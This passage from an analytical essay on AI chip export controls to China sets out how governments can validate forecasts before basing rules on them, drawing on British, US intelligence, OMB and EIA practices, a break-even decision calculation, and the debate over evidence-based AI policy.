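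More demand also won't produce more chips while factories are short of parts. CXMT has begun producing HBM3, a generation of memory that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of the HBM3 it makes is usable. If the rule cuts off half of the rented computing power, Huawei would have to make about 600,000 more H100-equivalents to replace it, on top of the 880,000 expected for 2026. The rule seems unlikely to bring that about by the end of 2027. It could do more to improve the software that runs on Huawei's chips.

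The two forecasts are therefore compatible. The rule could hold back China's computing power in 2028, as supporters expect, and still leave the country with a stronger chip industry in 2032, as opponents expect.

### What to look for by the end of 2027

Several observations over the next year would test these claims:

- **Licences granted.** The Bureau knows how much computing power it has approved for Chinese tenants. Publishing the total, without company names, would settle one of the three factors in the rule's reach.
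- **Use of the Johor sites.** If Chinese companies still use most of their capacity there in December 2027, whether under licences or the recommender exemption, the low-reach case is closer to the truth.
- **Rental prices.** If the rule works, renting an advanced Nvidia chip should become much more expensive in China than in Malaysia. If Chinese customers can easily get round it, the two prices should stay close together.
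- **Moonshot's releases.** Its next flagship would normally come out in January 2027, before existing providers need licences, so the date of the one after that is a better test.
- **Training on Chinese chips.** Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group calls 2027 "a critical year" for showing whether domestic systems can sustain long training runs. A detailed technical report on DeepSeek V5, with the number of Ascends and the share of training done on them, would be good evidence.
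- **Chinese chip output.** An increase supports Huang's view only if Huawei and CXMT produce more than analysts had forecast before November 2026, and if the extra chips don't contain smuggled memory.

ChinaTalk's estimate also needs to be compared against a fixed projection of what would have happened without the rule. By late 2027 analysts will have better data on China's chips and will be tempted to revise that projection. The total seems to have doubled between April and November 2026 partly through such revisions. ChinaTalk could prevent this kind of revision by publishing its month-by-month projection now, along with the delay it expects at the end of 2027 for several levels of reach. Analysts could then correct the starting estimate separately and see how much of any error came from it.

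## Safeguards before a forecast is used

An official who wants to base a rule on a forecast like ChinaTalk's needs more than a fixed projection to compare it with. Governments already use most of the necessary precautions in other fields. British civil servants follow the Government Analysis Function's *AQuA Book* (2025) when checking analysis. American intelligence agencies follow the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's (ODNI) *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive known as ICD 203. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set rules for outside review of important science in its *Final Information Quality Bulletin for Peer Review* (2005). The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) compares its old projections with what happened, most recently in its *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026).

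The table combines these practices into a procedure. The costs are rough judgements.

| Step | Fault it catches | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the decision and the claim it depends on | The forecast answers the wrong question | Officials must commit to a reason |
| 2. Define the terms and the resolution criterion | Nobody can agree whether the forecast came true | Days of drafting and a narrower claim |
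| 3. Publish the data, model and ranges | Hidden assumptions and mistakes in calculation | Smugglers and rivals can read them too |
| 4. Compare with a baseline and a backtest | A complicated method does no better than a trend line | Weeks, if past data exist |
| 5. Get reviews from people without a stake and from an informed opponent | Bias and overlooked evidence | Weeks or months |
| 6. Record short-term predictions | The method is already failing | Staff to keep checking |
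| 7. Set an expiry date and triggers for revision | Officials rely on an outdated forecast | Less certainty for companies |
| 8. Score the forecast afterwards | The same error recurs | Staff time, and some embarrassment |

### From a decision to a testable claim

Suppose a government is considering a two-year limit on exports of an AI chip to a rival country. The limit would have an effect only if the rival couldn't get enough comparable chips elsewhere, so officials need to test that assumption before relying on it.

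Under the British guidance, the official who requests an analysis signs a document that states the question and the level of risk they will accept. They should also explain how different degrees of uncertainty would affect the decision. American officials had no such record for the military limit of 2,000 MTOPS they chose in 1996.

The Government Analysis Function distinguishes between verification, which checks that an analysis meets its specification, and validation, which checks that it suits its purpose. An accurate count of Huawei's chips could pass verification but fail validation if the decision depends on the chips' processing power.

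A resolution criterion for the example might be that suppliers outside the controls deliver fewer than 200,000 H100-equivalents to the rival during 2027 and 2028. It should also specify whether smuggled chips count, how to convert each chip model to H100-equivalents, and whose figures to use.

The criterion needs a second data source in case the first disappears. EIA used to score its projections of the price of natural gas at the well, but it stopped reporting that price in 2013 and later scored its projections of the price power plants paid instead. Its average percentage error for American net gas imports also rose sharply as those imports approached zero, because even a small miss is large compared with a number near zero. Forecasts of China's H200 imports could have the same problem, so analysts should measure the errors in number of chips.

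### Publishing the work and choosing a baseline

British analysts should keep a log of their assumptions, recording how much each one matters, how reliable it is and who approved it. For the 2025 forecast that Huawei's output would fall, the most important assumption in the log would have been that the company's leading chips needed high-bandwidth memory.

Forecasters should also state the probability that the outcome will fall inside their range. The EIA publishes high and low cases without probabilities, and in some years gas production exceeded even the high-supply case. Without a stated probability, nobody can tell whether those misses were bad luck or the range was too narrow.

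Errors in past forecasts can help set the range around a new one. EIA's *AEO Retrospective Review* of its projections up to 2011 found an average error of 5.2 percent for petroleum consumption, but 33.3 percent for the price of imported crude oil. A user of a new EIA price projection could therefore add a realistic margin without building a model. Forecasters of chip output don't yet have a long enough record to do the same.

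The right baseline depends on what the forecast is for. The US Energy Information Administration's main projection assumes that current laws stay the same and that temporary policies end on schedule. It has therefore underestimated wind and solar power, because Congress repeatedly extended their tax credits. A projection under current rules is the right baseline for estimating what a new chip limit would change, but a poor guide to how many chips a rival will have, since other governments will change their rules too. Officials need both this projection and one that includes expected rule changes, and should label each clearly.

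### Reviewers with and without a stake

OMB's strictest peer review requirements cover scientific assessments that could have an impact of more than $500 million in a year, or that are novel, controversial or likely to set a precedent. With rare exceptions, scientists at the agency responsible for an assessment can't review it. The agency must check outside reviewers' investments, employers, grants and consulting work, and give the reviewers enough information to understand the data and assumptions. It must then publish the reviewers' report with a written response.

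OMB wants reviewers to judge the science and let officials decide how much precaution to take. It also recommends holding the review before an agency announces its options, because after the announcement the agency may be committed to one of them.

Reviewers without a stake may still share the forecaster's assumptions. OMB suggests inviting people with competing views, and notes that the National Academy of Sciences deliberately recruits some reviewers with strong opinions. For the chip limit, one such reviewer could be an engineer who thinks a foreign supplier will soon replace the lost supply and can name the factory. The engineer may work for an exporter, as long as the agency discloses this and people without a stake judge whether the objection is sound.

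The Congressional Research Service's *Peer Review* reports concerns that OMB's original proposal would create a central peer review system open to political manipulation or control by regulated companies. OMB's revised version gave agencies substantial discretion to decide which information is influential enough to need review, so an agency can avoid review by deciding that its forecast is not influential enough.

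Passing every check doesn't guarantee that a forecast is right, and neither OMB nor the British guidance measures how many errors review prevents. Britain's Department for Education made a mistake in its 2024–25 school funding allocations that its own checks missed. It then commissioned and published an independent review of what went wrong.

### Secret data and interested companies

OMB's rules don't apply to information that stays inside the government. They also exempt sensitive national security and foreign affairs information where review would interfere with secrecy or speed. The rules would therefore not cover many of the forecasts behind export controls.

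Forecasts that rely on secret data can still get an independent review. An agency can show classified data to a few cleared reviewers from outside the office that made the forecast, then publish the resolution criterion, the forecast range and the reviewers' conclusion. If even the range is too sensitive to publish, the agency can give a dated copy of the forecast to an auditor, who will score it later. Reviewers could have checked the confidential company data that the Commerce Department cited in defence of its 1996 rule in the same way.

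British departments can leave an important model off their public lists for reasons such as national security or commercial interests, but they need a senior analyst's agreement and a documented reason. The guidance also allows this when knowing about the model might change people's behaviour. For example, smugglers who learn which shipping routes an estimate leaves out could start using them.

An independent statistical office could collect companies' commercial data in confidence and publish only the totals. The *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022) states that, by law, the US Energy Information Administration's data and forecasts do not need approval from any other government official. A similar office for computing power would have been a more credible source for Huawei's capacity in 2025 than the official in charge of the export controls.

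Forecasts from interested companies need separate treatment. ICD 203 tells analysts to describe a source's motives and possible bias, but OMB's bulletin covers a company's study only if an agency plans to publish it. Nvidia's private report on Huawei would therefore have escaped OMB's requirements even though it may have influenced the H200 decision. Officials could adopt four rules for such reports:

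- Trace each figure to its original source, so that five reports based on one estimate count as one.
- Compare the forecast with what the company tells its investors, who can sue if it misleads them.
- Ask a company with the opposite interest for its own forecast of the same quantity.
- Keep a public record of how each company's earlier forecasts turned out.

OMB accepts that a conflict of interest is sometimes unavoidable because no one else has the necessary expertise, and it tells agencies to consider disclosing the conflict in such cases. Disclosure should be compulsory when the decision is worth billions to the company involved.

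### Early tests, expiry and scoring

If the claim about the rival's chips covers two years, the forecaster can also predict what should happen in the first six months. But EIA's record shows that early accuracy is weak evidence that the rest of a forecast will be accurate. EIA's 2015 projection of electricity generated from natural gas was 0.6 percent too high for the first year it covered, 14 percent too low for the second and 29 percent too low for the eighth. Early errors can also shrink, as in the 2019 edition, which was 7.7 percent too low for its second year and only 0.7 percent too low for its fourth.

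Early predictions should therefore also cover the causes of the later result. If a foreign supplier needs a new memory factory to fill the gap in 2028, a prediction of when it will install the factory's equipment is more informative than a count of the few chips it ships in early 2027.

British guidance recommends setting a "sunset date" after which nobody should use an analysis unless it has provisions for regular review. The right date depends on how fast the subject changes. If the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter keeps growing about 2.5-fold a year, an estimate of current sales with a 50 percent margin will be out of date in a little over five months (ln 1.5 / ln 2.5 = 0.44 years).

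Some events should trigger an earlier revision. ICD 203 asks analysts to identify developments that would change their judgement and to explain how each new judgement differs from the last. In the example, triggers could include a foreign supplier delivering 30,000 comparable chips in one quarter or introducing a design that doesn't need a scarce part.

Scoring past forecasts can show users which way to adjust new ones, even if the bias persists. The US Energy Information Administration's (EIA's) *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective Review, 2014* shows that the agency had overestimated energy intensity, the energy used per dollar of economic output, in 93 percent of its projections. In 2026 EIA still reported a tendency to overestimate it, which it attributes to the assumption that laws won't change. The retrospectives don't show whether scoring has made EIA's projections more accurate.

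Intelligence agencies have had more difficulty. In 1976, the Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with putting percentages into two of its main product lines, according to an account published by the CIA. After the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, Congress required regular evaluations of how well intelligence reports express uncertainty, as National Intelligence University recounts. The resulting standards include accuracy, but someone who grades a report soon after publication usually can't know whether its predictions will come true. Van Gelder (2019) also questions whether the rating method is reliable and valid.

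The agencies may not use the prescribed probability scale much either. A former analyst who had written and edited thousands of assessments wrote in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage of them used it. This is one person's recollection, but it is a reason to make a named office with its own budget responsible for scoring forecasts.

### How much certainty a decision needs

Officials sometimes have to act on a forecast that is more likely wrong than right. Let p be the probability that a measure is needed, C the cost of acting needlessly and L the loss from failing to act when needed. Acting has an expected loss of (1 − p)C, and not acting has an expected loss of pL. Acting is better when

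p > C / (C + L)

The fraction on the right is the break-even probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chip limit costs exporters $2 billion over two years. It prevents $10 billion of harm if the rival can't get comparable chips elsewhere, and none if the rival can. C is then $2 billion. L is $8 billion, because the government that fails to act suffers $10 billion of harm but saves the $2 billion. The break-even probability is 2 / (2 + 8) = 20 percent.

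Nobody can measure harm to national security exactly, but only the ratio of L to C matters. An official can ask whether wrongly doing nothing would be more or less than four times as bad as imposing a needless limit.

The break-even probability also depends on how well the limit works. If smuggling and rented chips halve its effect, it prevents only $5 billion of harm, L falls to $3 billion and the break-even probability doubles to 40 percent. If the limit prevents $2 billion or less, it isn't worth adopting even when the rival has no other supplier. Officials therefore have to forecast leakage as carefully as foreign supply.

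Vague wording and overconfidence do the most harm near the break-even probability. In ICD 203, "unlikely" covers 20 to 45 percent, so an official whose break-even probability is 40 percent can't tell which side of it the forecast falls on. If the forecasters are as overconfident as the officials in Friedman's survey, an event they call 10 percent likely could have a probability well above the 20 percent at which the limit becomes worthwhile.

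OMB suggests asking reviewers whether more research is likely to reduce the key uncertainties. Suppose the government initially sees a 30 percent chance that the rival lacks other suppliers, and a six-month study will give the right answer 80 percent of the time. Assume also that the costs are spread evenly over time, so each half-year of an unnecessary limit costs $0.5 billion and each half-year without a necessary one costs $2 billion.

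| Policy | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Never adopt the limit | $2.40 billion |
| Adopt it for two years without a study | $1.40 billion |
| Wait for the study, then decide | $1.17 billion |
| Adopt it now, then use the study to decide whether to keep it | $0.92 billion |

If the study finds that the rival lacks other suppliers, the probability rises to 63 percent and the limit is worth having, but if it finds the opposite, the probability falls to 10 percent and the limit is not worth having. If the government adopts the limit at once, it faces an expected loss of $0.35 billion in the first six months (0.7 × 0.5) and $0.57 billion from possible errors in the study. If it waits, the expected loss in the first six months rises to $0.60 billion (0.3 × 2). The government should therefore commission the study and adopt the limit while it waits for the results.

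A study has no value if neither result would change the decision. If the government had started at 60 percent, an unfavourable result would have lowered the probability only to 27 percent, which is still above break-even.

The case for imposing the limit before the study is finished also depends on being able to undo its effects. If foreign buyers switch to another supplier and never return, six months of an unnecessary limit will cost more than the sales lost in that time. If the total cost exceeds roughly $0.9 billion, waiting for the study is better.

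### Does demanding validation favour inaction?

A year-long review can outlast the problem it was meant to address, particularly when other developers match leading models within months. Companies that oppose a rule can also keep asking for more evidence. This was the subject of a debate about "evidence-based AI policy" in 2024 and 2025.

The debate grew partly out of SB 1047, a California bill that Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed in 2024. They argued that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on empirical evidence. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers adopt "highly committal policy".

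Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard of evidence can prevent governments from getting the evidence they need. Developers disclose information selectively, and researchers tend to neglect harms that are hard to measure. The paper also points out that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries used calls for more research to delay regulation.

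Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it, for example by requiring them to register models or report their computing power. They accept that weak evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule will produce evidence. None of the seven jurisdictions they reviewed in February 2025 fully required developers to document their computing power.

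This argument applies strongly to forecasts of AI's spread. Epoch AI has had to guess whether many models exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, and estimates of how many chips Chinese companies rent disagree partly because neither the renters nor the owners have to publish the figures. A reporting requirement would help both supporters and opponents of controls, whichever side's forecast is right.

The historical comparison is weaker, because Casper and colleagues chose cases in which the danger proved real. Alarming forecasts can also be wrong, as Kennedy's nuclear forecast was. Casper and colleagues also call the burden of misdirected paperwork practically negligible compared with the risks of AI, although the size of those risks is itself disputed. They are probably right about a simple register of models, but intrusive reporting requirements might lead a foreign data centre to buy from a supplier that doesn't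 impose them.

Casper and colleagues found that *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* did not disclose the for-profit ties of five of its 17 authors, one of whom was a vice president at Meta. These ties don't refute the article's argument, but readers should have known about them. People who call for more evidence and people who call for action should both declare their interests.

The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Bommasani and his co-authors wanted the high standard only for highly committal policy, which excludes most process rules. After the veto, Newsom worked with researchers on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published in June 2025. Substantive rules such as the chip limit are harder cases because they commit the government to a good deal. For these rules, the break-even calculation improves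 on a fixed standard of evidence, since it also counts what the government loses by waiting.

When time is short, officials can adopt a provisional rule with a review date and postpone some of the checks. Britain allows urgent analysis to skip steps when the need outweighs the risk of poor quality, though the analyst can't be the only person who checks it. If an agency faces an unavoidable deadline, OMB prefers that it defer peer review rather than cancel it. Even in a day, officials can write down the claim, the criterion and a range, have one independent person read them, and set a date for the full review. The Commerce Department could have done this before it restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026.

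Provisional rules may stay in force after they are no longer justified, even if they have end dates. Congress, for example, repeatedly extended the American tax credits for wind and solar power. To prevent this, a rule could expire automatically unless officials publish a score for the original forecast and a new forecast that justifies renewal. But a missed deadline could then remove a limit that is still needed. When the latest probability is well above break-even, a short automatic extension while officials finish the review is safer.

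A provisional rule can also keep officials from seeing the evidence they need to review it. While Washington banned H200 sales, for example, officials could not see how many Beijing would allow in. The review therefore has to rely on evidence still available under the rule, such as the output of foreign factories. Officials could also license a small quantity of chips as a trial. If the rival's government turns them away, as Beijing largely did with the H200, officials will know that lifting the limit would bring exporters fewer sales than forecast.
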